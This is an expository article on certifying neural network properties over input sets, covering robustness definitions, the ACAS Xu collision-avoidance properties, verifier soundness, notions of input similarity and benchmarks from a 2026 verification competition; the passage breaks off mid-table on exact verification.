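# Certifying neural network safety properties over sets of similar inputs

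## What a certificate over a set of inputs says

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove statements about trained neural networks. Each statement covers a set of inputs, usually infinite, such as every image that differs slightly from a given photograph or every combination of sensor readings within stated ranges. A proof of such a statement is a certificate. Researchers also call a statistical statement about a set of inputs a certificate if it has a stated probability of error.

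The field joins two older subjects, neural networks and program verification. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces both to Alan Turing, who described a simple kind of learning network in 1948 and a year later proved that a short program for computing factorials was correct. Nobody can prove in the same way that a network recognises cats correctly, because there is no mathematical definition of a cat picture to check it against. But people can specify particular things the network should or should not do, and try to prove that it meets those requirements.

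The usual alternative to proof is testing. Engineers train a network on finitely many examples, test it on some more, and then rely on it for inputs that nobody has tested. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) argue in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that because each test settles only one input, testing cannot suffice in avionics or medical diagnosis, where the relevant claim is about every admissible input.

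### Networks, scores and margins

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer, with no loops. Each node in a layer multiplies the values of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

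ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b turns its input values v into ReLU(Wv + b), though the output layer usually omits the ReLU. Since a ReLU is linear on each side of zero and bends at zero, the whole network is linear within each of many small regions and bends where they meet. These bends make proofs about such networks hard.

A classifier outputs one score for each class and assigns the input to the class with the highest score. Many classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, but this never changes their order, so a proof about the predicted class doesn't need to include softmax.

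The margin measures how clearly the correct class wins. If s_j(x) is the score of class j on input x, and c is the correct class, then

margin(x) = s_c(x) − (the largest s_j(x) with j ≠ c)

Suppose a network is given an image of a handwritten seven and scores "seven" at 4.1, "one" at 3.2 and "four" at 0.5. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, which here is 0.9. Because the margin is positive, the network classifies the image correctly. A negative margin would mean that a wrong class scored highest.

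A large margin at one input guarantees nothing about nearby inputs. An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that someone has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. For images, the change can be too small to see. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) credits the discovery of adversarial examples to Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. The discovery led to much of the early work on verification, which tried to prove that no such examples exist near a given image.

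### Properties

A property is a claim of the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this condition". Its precondition picks out the inputs and its postcondition restricts the outputs. If X is the input set, f the network and ψ the condition on its output, the property is

for all x in X: ψ(f(x))

An input x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false is a counterexample. Albarghouthi gives a simple example without a network, using the function r = x + 1, the precondition x ≤ 0.1 and the postcondition r ≤ 1. At x = 0.1 the result is 1.1, so 0.1 is a counterexample and the property is false, even though many other inputs, such as x = −5, satisfy the postcondition.

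Many preconditions rest on a distance between inputs, and there are several ways to measure one. Write d for the list of differences between two inputs, coordinate by coordinate. The l-infinity norm is the largest single difference, and the l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance:

‖d‖∞ = max |dᵢ|

‖d‖₂ = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

The l1 norm, which is less common, adds the absolute differences together. The choice of norm matters a great deal in high dimensions. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an l-infinity distance of 0.1 but an l2 distance of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in either norm. So a limit of 0.2 in l-infinity includes the slightly brighter image and excludes the one with a single changed pixel, while a limit of 1 in l2 includes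 the image with the changed pixel and excludes the brighter one.

An input's neighbourhood is the set of inputs within a stated distance of it. In two dimensions, an l-infinity neighbourhood is a square and an l2 neighbourhood is a disc. The square is easier for many solvers because it is a separate interval for each coordinate. Gopinath and colleagues grouped some of their data by l2 distance but had to verify with l1 because their solver accepted only piecewise linear constraints.

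### Local and targeted robustness

Most verification research concerns local robustness. For a given norm and radius ε, a network is locally robust at an input x₀ with correct class c if it assigns class c to every input x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses this definition with the l-infinity norm.

For a certificate to hold, the smallest margin anywhere in the neighbourhood must be positive. Verifiers can establish this by proving a positive lower bound on that margin, without computing it exactly. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes this lower bound as central to verification.

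Calling a network "robust" means little without stating a radius. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used the solver of the same name to test five arbitrary inputs to a network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For three of the inputs, it proved that no change of up to 0.1 in l-infinity distance would alter the output class. For the other two, the proof succeeded at 0.025 but failed at 0.05.

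A classifier can't be robust around every input, because it has to change its answer somewhere. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of a legitimate boundary should get different labels. Gopinath and colleagues make this objection to the simplest global definition of robustness. Certificates therefore cover only neighbourhoods of chosen inputs, and choosing those inputs well is a separate problem.

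Sometimes full local robustness is more than anyone needs. Gopinath and colleagues take the example of a driverless car that reads traffic lights. Mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable; mistaking red for green is not. They therefore define targeted robustness, which rules out one particular wrong label t over an input set. To prove it, they show that the correct class always outscores t:

for all x in X: s_c(x) > s_t(x)

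This condition is slightly stronger than necessary to rule out the answer t. At some input, t might outscore the correct class while a third label outscores both, so the network would be wrong but would not answer t. If the condition holds for every wrong label, the whole set is safe.

A solver can sometimes prove that a network never assigns a particular wrong label to any input in a set, even when it can't rule out every wrong label. Gopinath and colleagues divided the known inputs of an ACAS Xu network into clusters that shared a label, and ran a solver on the 40 densest with a limit of 12 hours each. The solver excluded every wrong label for 18 clusters, and for another nine it excluded some wrong labels but ran out of time on the rest.

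### Functional safety: the ACAS Xu networks

Robustness concerns how a network's outputs compare with each other, whereas a functional safety property specifies what the network must do in a described situation, even if no example in the data resembles it. Writing such a property requires knowledge of the application. The best-known set of such properties comes from ACAS Xu.

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing in the 2010s. It takes measurements of the drone's own flight and of an intruding aircraft, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up the advisory in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is large for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore explored replacing the table with neural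 networks, and an early prototype used 45 small ones that together need less than three megabytes.

Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in all, and five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

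There is a separate network for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds), which makes 45 networks. The system chooses the advisory with the *lowest* score, the reverse of the usual convention.

Before the networks, certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks that respond to a continuous range of inputs, since a fault can sit between the simulated cases. They wrote ten properties and tried to prove them. Property φ3 concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone; in that situation the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols:

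if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then s_COC > the smallest of the other four scores.

The angles allow the intruder to be up to about three degrees off the nose and a little over two degrees off an exactly opposite heading. At these speeds the two aircraft would close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second. The input set is a small part of all possible encounters, but it contains infinitely many, and a proof covers them all.

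The ten properties have served as a standard test for verifiers ever since. These were the results in 2017:

| Property | Situation and required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Intruder distant and much slower: COC score at most 1500 | 45 | 41 hold, 4 timeouts |
| φ2 | Same situation: COC does not have the highest (worst) score | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated |
| φ3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not COC | 42 | all hold |
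| φ4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: not COC | 42 | all hold |
| φ5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | holds |
| φ6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: COC | 1 | holds |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: COC or weak left | 1 | violated |
| φ9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | holds |
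| φ10 | Intruder far away: COC | 1 | holds |

The counterexample to φ8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, a fault that the developers planned to fix by retraining. The 35 violations of φ2, however, turned out to be acceptable behaviour, so that property was wrong, or at least too strict. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may score COC badly even when the intruder is far away.

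Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a version of this set with 186 queries, which runs φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and allows 116 seconds for each query. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, resolved every query, finding that 139 properties hold and 47 do not. It took under half a second to find a counterexample to φ7, which Reluplex had failed to resolve.

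Property φ3 also fails on the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out. These handle cases where the previous advisory was COC and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation, so COC may well be sensible advice there. Only someone who knows the system can tell whether a property that is right for the other 42 networks is also right for these three.

For this reason, Albarghouthi argues that specification is harder than verification. Even proofs of all the properties φ1 to φ10 would leave large parts of the input space uncovered. They also would not establish whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids a collision. That depends on how the aircraft flies as well as on the network, and Katz and colleagues left the question for later work.

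The form of the precondition also limits which properties people can express. Verifiers of the ACAS Xu networks typically take one interval per input. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) instead stores the original tables as binary decision diagrams and checks conditions that relate several inputs.

### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

To check the property "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))", a verifier usually searches for a counterexample, an x in X that makes ψ(f(x)) false. If the search proves that none exists, the query is unsatisfiable, so the tool returns "unsat" and the property is verified. If it finds one, the tool returns "sat" and the property is violated. Otherwise the verdict is unknown. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), a study of a classifier for use in space, the solver Marabou could return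 an inconclusive result either because it ran out of time or because it could not fully resolve the network's non-linear activations.

A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "verified" or "violated". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returned "unknown" to every query would be sound but useless. Completeness takes a lot of computation, and a complete verifier may not finish in the time available. Katz and colleagues proved their procedure complete, but it still timed out on φ7 and on four of the networks for φ1.

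Incomplete verifiers gain speed by giving up the guarantee of an answer. They compute bounds on the network's output that may be looser than its true range. If the bounds are tight enough, they prove the property. Otherwise the verdict is unknown, even if the property is true, so an unknown verdict is evidence of neither a fault nor safety.

A reported violation is easier for an outsider to check than a "verified" verdict. Anyone with the network can run it on the alleged counterexample and look at the output, but a bare "verified" comes with no comparable test. So when tools disagree, the competition's organisers count a reported violation as correct only if its counterexample works.

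A verdict also depends on whether the tool models the network's arithmetic as exact or rounded. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, while solvers often treat networks as functions of exact real numbers. The paper presents a new version of the standard language for writing these queries. The old version had no way to specify which arithmetic was meant.

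### A network with two neurons

The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

The property is that y > 0 on the whole square of inputs, which is the l-infinity neighbourhood of radius 1 around (0, 0). If we think of y as a margin, the property amounts to local robustness at that point.

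At (0, 0) both neurons are 0 and y = 2.5. At (0.5, 0) both neurons are 0.5 and y = 1.5. At (1, 1) the first neuron is 2, the second is 0, and y = 0.5. This is the minimum over the square, and the network reaches it at every point where x₁ = 1. The correct verdict is therefore "verified", with a margin of 0.5. A verifier whose lower bound on y is too low by 0.5 or more cannot reach that verdict from the bound alone.

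### Three claims of different strength

People call networks "verified" or "safe" based on quite different findings. A small change to the example shows how these findings can differ. If we replace 2.5 with 1.99, then y = −0.01 wherever x₁ = 1, so the property is false. But y is zero or negative only in a thin strip along one edge, about 0.25 percent of the square.

"The property holds for all inputs in the set" is a false claim about this network, and a sound verifier will never return it.

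If the inputs are drawn uniformly from the square, the property fails with probability at most 1 percent. If real inputs cluster near x₁ = 1 instead, the failure rate could be anything up to 100 percent, so a claim of this kind is meaningless unless it specifies the input distribution. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds on such a probability for ACAS Xu networks. This probability may be the right quantity for random sensor noise, but it is of little help against an attacker who can deliberately choose an input in the strip.

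Even a violation probability of zero does not prove that a property holds for all inputs. With the constant set to 2, y is positive everywhere except on the edge x₁ = 1, where it equals zero. The edge has no area, so a uniform random draw lands on it with probability zero, but the claim that y > 0 for all inputs is still false.

"No failure found" is a weaker claim still. Someone who tries 100 uniformly random inputs on the network with the constant 1.99 will miss the strip entirely about 78 times out of 100, and can then truthfully report that the test found no failures. Deliberate search works better than random testing, and attack algorithms that follow the slope of the network's output towards a mistake are good at finding adversarial examples. But as Gopinath and colleagues note, these searches are incomplete, so a failed attack doesn't guarantee that no counterexample exists. SoundnessBench,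 a benchmark in the 2026 competition, contains deliberately planted counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding.

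## Which inputs count as similar

To prove a property over a set of similar inputs, researchers must first decide which inputs are similar. They use two notions of similarity, the neighbourhood and the equivalence class, which are easy to confuse.

In symbols, the neighbourhood of radius ε around an input x₀ is

N(x₀) = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε}

An equivalence class starts from a relation between inputs, written x ~ y, which treats x and y as interchangeable. Three conditions must hold for all inputs x, y and z:

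- x ~ x (the relation is reflexive)
- if x ~ y, then y ~ x (symmetric)
- if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z (transitive)

The equivalence class of x is the set of all inputs y with x ~ y, and each input belongs to exactly one class. Examples of equivalence relations are "has the same true label as" and "gets the same label from this network as".

If two inputs count as similar when they lie within distance ε of each other, similarity is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.5 degrees, a reading of 20.0 is similar to 20.4, and 20.4 is similar to 20.8, but 20.0 is not similar to 20.8. Neighbourhoods therefore overlap, and one input usually belongs to infinitely many of them.

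A proof of local robustness shows that the network assigns every input in a neighbourhood to the same class. The proof is useful only if those inputs also share the same *true* class. No solver can check this, because nobody has a formula for the true classes, so a person has to judge whether it holds.

### Why no useful classifier can respect every close pair

It is tempting to drop the reference point x₀ and demand that all similar inputs get the same label, wherever they are. This demand has a surprising consequence. Take three premises:

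1. The classifier gives every input exactly one label.
2. Any two inputs within distance ε of each other get the same label.
3. The input space is connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces.

Because the space is connected, a finite chain of inputs with steps no longer than ε links any two inputs a and b. (In a box, the chain can follow the straight line between them.) By the second premise, each input in the chain has the same label as the one before it. Having the same label is transitive, so a and b have the same label even if they are far apart. Since a and b could be any inputs, the classifier is constant.

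A smaller ε only makes the chain longer. With an l-infinity limit of 0.1, any MNIST image can be turned into any other in at most ten steps, because pixel values range from 0 to 1. Most of the intermediate images don't look like any particular digit, but the second premise applies to them too.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using continuity. A classifier's scores can vary smoothly with the input, but its label changes abruptly at the boundary between classes, so the label can't vary smoothly unless it is constant. A useful classifier must violate at least one of the three premises, and researchers have tried relaxing each of them.

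### Exempting the boundary

Local robustness weakens the second premise most, because it applies only to pairs that include one of a few chosen inputs. The chain therefore breaks as soon as it leaves a chosen input's neighbourhood, but the certificate doesn't cover any inputs outside these neighbourhoods.

Another option is to let the classifier abstain. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra output, ⊥, for inputs too close to a decision boundary. Its definition of global robustness requires two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label unless at least one of them gets ⊥. A chain of similar inputs can then pass from "cat" to ⊥ to "dog" without breaking the rule. *Position* (2025) describes the effect as replacing an infinitely thin decision boundary with a margin between the classes.

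Any classifier can meet this definition if it answers only on inputs where its local robustness is certified at radius ε/2. A classifier that always abstains also meets it, so the guarantee means little unless accuracy is reported too. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), which covers classifiers built from decision trees, objects that the definition can't assess existing classifiers because they weren't trained to abstain. They first need a wrapper that returns ⊥ where the analysis fails.

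Ties have the same effect as abstentions. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a function on the number line whose two classes tie everywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and allows either label for a tied input. Any two inputs within distance 1 then share an allowed label, although the far left and the far right belong to different classes. The paper calls such functions "very artificial", and ordinary networks are unlikely to have boundaries like this.

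The third premise fails if the inputs include categorical fields, such as yes-or-no answers, because these divide the input space into separate pieces. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) discuss two earlier methods that partition the inputs this way and compare only pairs within the same piece. They object that all inputs in a piece must then have the same label, which rules out any classifier that distinguishes classes by continuous measurements.

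### Conditions on confidence and on scores

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues instead apply the second premise only where the network is confident. A network's confidence is the softmax probability of the class it predicts. Their condition, for a threshold τ, is

if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ, then x and y get the same label.

The network therefore assigns a single label throughout a neighbourhood of each input where its confidence exceeds τ. The label may still change elsewhere, as long as the network's confidence is τ or lower near the decision boundary.

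Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider this condition too strict. Suppose a network labels an image "dog" with 95 percent confidence, and a small change to the image switches the label to "cat" with 60 percent confidence. If the system rejects every label below 80 percent, the wrong label does no harm. They therefore propose a symmetric condition, which forbids a change of label only if the network's confidence exceeds τ on both inputs.

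Their one-dimensional example shows how the two conditions differ. A network gives the score x to class A and 0 to class B, so its confidence exceeds 0.75 only when x is above ln 3 (about 1.10) or below −ln 3. With ε = 1.5, the symmetric condition holds because the two confident regions are about 2.2 apart. The original condition fails because the network confidently answers A at x = 1.1 but answers B at x = −0.4, which is only 1.5 away.

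Their tool, TwoSafe, checks both conditions. Earlier work on global robustness with confidence had stopped at networks with 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe handled an ACAS Xu network with 300, and a network with 500 that recognises human activities (HAR) from 561 sensor features. With a limit of two hours per query, some of the results were:

| Network | ε | τ | Original condition | Symmetric condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
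| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | holds (6,914 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | holds (6,742 s) | holds (6,355 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | holds (182 s) | holds (146 s) |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | violated (11 s) |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | timeout | timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | holds (11 s) |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | holds (2.5 s) | holds (7 s) |

The counterexample for HAR at τ = 0.6 also disproves the original condition, because any pair that violates the symmetric condition violates the stricter original too. The HAR results cover the whole normalised input space, which is a far broader claim than robustness around a few test inputs. But they allow only small changes, since each input ranges from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.01 is half a percent of that range. The ACAS Xu results cover only one box of inputs, with ε = 0.001.

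*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead looks for the lowest confidence level at which a network is globally robust. The usefulness of any such level depends on how reliable the network's confidence is. Dividing all the scores by a large number changes no label, but it can push every confidence below τ, so that the condition holds only because it applies to no inputs. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, acknowledge this reliance on confidence and point to research on calibration, which trains networks so that their confidence matches how often their predictions are correct.

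It is also possible to ignore labels and limit how fast the scores change. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, require that for any two inputs x and x′ in a region D,

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then |s_j(x) − s_j(x′)| < κ for every class j.

The property allows the label to change near a decision boundary, as long as each score changes by less than κ. An input whose top score leads every other score by at least 2κ keeps its label, because these changes are too small to close the gap.

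Reluplex could check this condition over a region only for networks with a few dozen nodes, compared with several hundred for local robustness. Katz and colleagues therefore tested a local version, with x fixed, at five inputs to an ACAS Xu network, using a distance limit of 0.018. The condition held at three of the five inputs for κ = 0.01, four for κ = 0.02, and all five for κ = 0.03. At one input, Reluplex took five seconds to refute the condition for κ = 0.01 and more than ten hours, on a single machine, to prove it for κ = 0.03.

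### Properties of pairs

Global robustness compares two runs of the same network, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs. Computer scientists call such claims 2-safety properties. The usual way to check one is self-composition, which places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one network with twice as many inputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and makes splitting the problem into regions less effective. If a verifier cuts the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.5 and checks the halves separately, it never compares 0.45 with 0.55. TwoSafe avoids this by letting the parts overlap.

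Monotonicity is another property of pairs. It requires that the output never falls when a particular input rises and the others stay the same:

if xᵢ ≤ xᵢ′ and all other coordinates are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

In the two-neuron example, the output y never rises when x₁ rises, so −y is monotone in x₁. Neither y nor −y is monotone in x₂, because when x₁ = 0 the output is 2.5 − |x₂|, which rises until x₂ = 0 and then falls. The two inputs that a monotonicity property compares can be far apart, so similarity here has little to do with distance.

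Ladner and colleagues list two benchmarks with monotonicity properties. NN4Sys includes networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, and its specifications require a larger output for a larger input. A Collins Aerospace benchmark covers networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components and checks monotonic shifts of 5 to 20 percent from a given data point.

Fairness can be defined in the same way. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues discuss a definition that requires the same decision for any two people who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, but whose other attributes lie within ε of each other. With ε = 0, "identical apart from gender" is an equivalence relation, and the classifier can make different decisions for different equivalence classes. With a positive ε, the chain argument applies again, because a chain can alternate between genders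 while the other attributes gradually change.

Until recently, people had no standard way to write such properties. The first version of the specification language VNN-LIB allowed only one network with one input and one output, so users merged two copies into a single model file before verification. Roy and colleagues point out that the solver then could not share bounds between the copies, and that the verified file was not the one people would deploy. In version 2.0, a query can declare a network f and a second network marked "equal-to f", which has its own input and output variables. The query's assertions can relate the two inputs and the two outputs. Another marker, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format.

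### Distance as a stand-in for meaning

Most certificates still concern norm balls, which contain every input within a distance ε of a given input, measured by the l-infinity or l2 norm. Whoever picks ε is responsible for judging that the inputs in the ball are similar. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) explicitly leave the choice of region to the user, on the assumption that a human observer would give all its points the same class.

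One value of ε rarely suits every input. Katz and colleagues note that an input deep inside a class should have a large safe neighbourhood, while a tiny one may be acceptable near a legitimate boundary. Leino and colleagues prove that ε must also be less than half the distance between any two differently labelled inputs where the classifier is to be robust at radius ε. Otherwise the midpoint between the two inputs would lie in both neighbourhoods and would need both labels.

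A norm ball may include inputs that cannot occur. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes unconstrained inputs from those that must satisfy constraints or follow a distribution, and observes that tools based on automated reasoning assume unconstrained inputs. A counterexample from such a tool may therefore be an impossible input.

A norm ball may include inputs whose true class differs from that of the input at its centre. For example, a handwritten 3 with white strokes on black can be made to look much like an 8 by fading the strokes to a brightness of 0.6 and painting the missing parts of the 8 at 0.4. The resulting image lies within an l-infinity radius of 0.4 of the original. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every MNIST image contains the uniform mid-grey image, so no classifier can be robust around two images with different labels.

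Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call an altered input an invariance-based adversarial example when its true label changes but the network's answer does not. They made small changes to images that altered the class according to human labellers, but stayed within the radius at which certified networks provably keep their answer. The certificates were mathematically correct, but in these cases the answer they guaranteed was wrong.

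Conversely, a large change in distance may not change the meaning. Moving a digit three pixels to the side turns some pixels from black to white, which is an l-infinity distance of 1. A ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so no useful l-infinity ball includes the shifted digit. The l2 norm has a similar problem. Brightening every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.15 is harmless and gives an l2 distance of 4.2, but a ball of that radius also allows 17 pixels to go from black to white, enough to add a short bar to a 1 and turn it into a 7.

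*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that most work on defences against small perturbations does not correspond to any specific security threat. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and has no reason to keep the change too small to see. Many attackers also do not start from a given input. A spammer, for example, can write any message that gets past the filter and still sells the product.

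Defenders of norm balls can argue that robustness within them is a minimum requirement, because a network that fails under invisible changes is unlikely to withstand visible ones. In some applications a box of inputs is also the natural set, as with the ACAS Xu networks, whose sensors report distances, angles and speeds. Neither argument helps much with cases like the stop sign, where researchers have to define the set by something other than distance to one image.

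### Sets built from labelled data

DeepSafe, the method of Gopinath and colleagues, takes its sets from the data. It uses k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into k clusters by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre and then moving each centre to the average of its points. DeepSafe adds the labels:

1. Run k-means on all inputs with known labels, with k equal to the number of labels.
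2. If a cluster contains more than one label, run k-means again inside it, with k equal to the number of labels there. Repeat until every cluster has a single label.
3. Give each cluster a radius r equal to the average distance of its members from the centre. The distance of the farthest member would reach into sparse territory, where the label may change.
4. Rank the clusters by density, the number of members divided by r, and discard the sparse ones.
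5. For each remaining cluster and each wrong label, ask Reluplex for an input within r of the centre on which the wrong label scores at least as high as the cluster's label. Start with the wrong label that scores highest at the centre, since it is the likeliest to produce a counterexample.

Inputs within r of a cluster's centre count as similar because the cluster's members share a known label and, by hypothesis, so does every other input within that distance. The clusters divide the known data into equivalence classes, but the balls around their centres can overlap, and they leave parts of the input space uncovered.

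For one ACAS Xu network, clustering about 2.66 million labelled inputs produced 7,100 clusters with more than one member and left 146 inputs on their own. Of the 40 densest clusters, Reluplex proved 27 fully or partly safe, timed out for every label on three, and found counterexamples in six. The paper does not account for the other four. The network's developers thought a counterexample plausible only if its heading and speeds matched those of nearby known inputs. Under that restriction, two of the six clusters with counterexamples no longer had any. The developers accepted the counterexamples in the remaining four of those six as genuine errors but considered them unimportant border cases.

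Clustering 60,000 MNIST images produced 4,524 clusters with several members and 3,029 single images. None of the ten densest clusters was safe. Reluplex found counterexamples for all nine wrong labels in eight of them. In the two densest, it found counterexamples for every wrong label except the one with the lowest score at the cluster's centre.

The ACAS Xu proofs cover only part of each cluster's region, because DeepSafe formed the clusters with l2 distance but verified them with l1. An l1 ball lies inside the l2 ball of the same radius, so any counterexample is inside the cluster (the paper prints the inequality backwards, but its conclusion is right). In five dimensions, however, the l1 ball fills only about 5 percent of the l2 ball's volume, and a "safe" result applies only to that part. Gopinath and colleagues also warn that if the training data are unrepresentative, the network and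 the cluster may agree on a wrong label.

### Inputs that share an activation pattern

A ReLU is active when its input is positive. Two inputs share an activation pattern if exactly the same ReLUs are active on both. This is an equivalence relation, so the patterns divide the input space completely. The two-neuron example has four classes:

- both neurons active, where x₁ > |x₂| and y = 2.5 − 2x₁
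- only h₁ active, in the triangle at the top of the square, where y = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂
- only h₂ active, in the triangle at the bottom, where y = 2.5 − x₁ + x₂
- neither active, in the triangle on the left, where y = 2.5

Within each class, y is linear and its lowest value is at a corner, so a few evaluations are enough to check the property for infinitely many inputs. This makes activation patterns useful for proofs, but they are a poor guide to similarity, because the network's own weights are the only basis for the grouping. The inputs (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are almost identical but fall into different classes. The inputs (0.01, 0) and (1, 0) share a class, although their outputs are 2.48 and 0.5. If we replace the constant 2.5 with 1.99, only the second output becomes negative, so inputs with the same pattern can get different answers. There are also very many classes. A network with 300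 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, though many of them match no input.

### Rotations, camera movements and learned changes

For images, people can often describe harmless changes directly, such as when the camera turns slightly or the object moves. We know these changes are harmless because the object itself stays the same. Their size still has to be limited, because a one-degree rotation preserves a digit's class but 180 of them in a row turn a 6 into a 9. So "differs by at most one degree" isn't transitive either.

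The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 competition applies this idea to indoor robots. Its designers start from a dense three-dimensional map of a room and compute what a camera would see as it moves along one axis or rotates around another. The network must assign the same label, out of 20, to every image in the set. The true set of images depends on a single number, the camera's displacement. For the competition, though, the designers record the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and verify the box of all images whose pixels stay within those ranges. The box has 5,376 dimensions, and most of its images correspond to no camera position because their pixels vary independently.

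The movements are also tiny. Ladner and colleagues give 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. A rotation that small shifts the view of an object five metres away by about 0.02 millimetres. A certificate limited to such movements excludes almost every movement a robot would make and any change in lighting.

When nobody can write the change as a formula, a second network can learn it. The competition's benchmark on distribution shifts joins an MNIST classifier to a generative network, which produces a sheared version of a digit from an image and a few extra numbers. The verifier checks every image that the generator can produce when those numbers vary within a ball. Because the generator defines the set, the set wrongly includes any digit that the generator distorts beyond recognition and omits any realistic kind of shear that it never learned.

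### Boxes around paraphrases

Pixel changes such as brightening don't apply to sentences, and changing one word may reverse a sentence's meaning. The safeNLP benchmark therefore works with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a sentence. It uses two datasets, one of questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human and one of medical queries. For each sentence in the positive class, variants come from character and word changes and from paraphrases by the language model Vicuna. The set of similar inputs is the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. The property to verify is that a small classifier assigns the positive class to every point in this box. The benchmark has 1,080 such verification queries, each with a 20-second limit.

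Treating the inputs in this set as similar assumes that the programs that produced the variants preserved the meaning. If Vicuna writes a bad paraphrase, the box expands to include it. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and even with perfect paraphrases, most of its points need not be the embedding of any sentence, while some may be embeddings of sentences with a different meaning. A user's own rewording may also fall outside the box, because the box reflects only the variants that someone generated. The proof doesn't cover the model that turns the user's words into those 30 numbers, only the small classifier.

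## Exact verification and why it is hard

Within a single activation pattern, a ReLU network is a linear function, and the conditions that keep each neuron active or inactive are linear inequalities. Finding the lowest output within a pattern therefore means minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which fast algorithms can solve.

An exact verifier can solve one linear program for each pattern. For the two-neuron example, this gives four:

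| Active neurons | Region of the square | y in that region | Minimum | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | x₁ = 1 |
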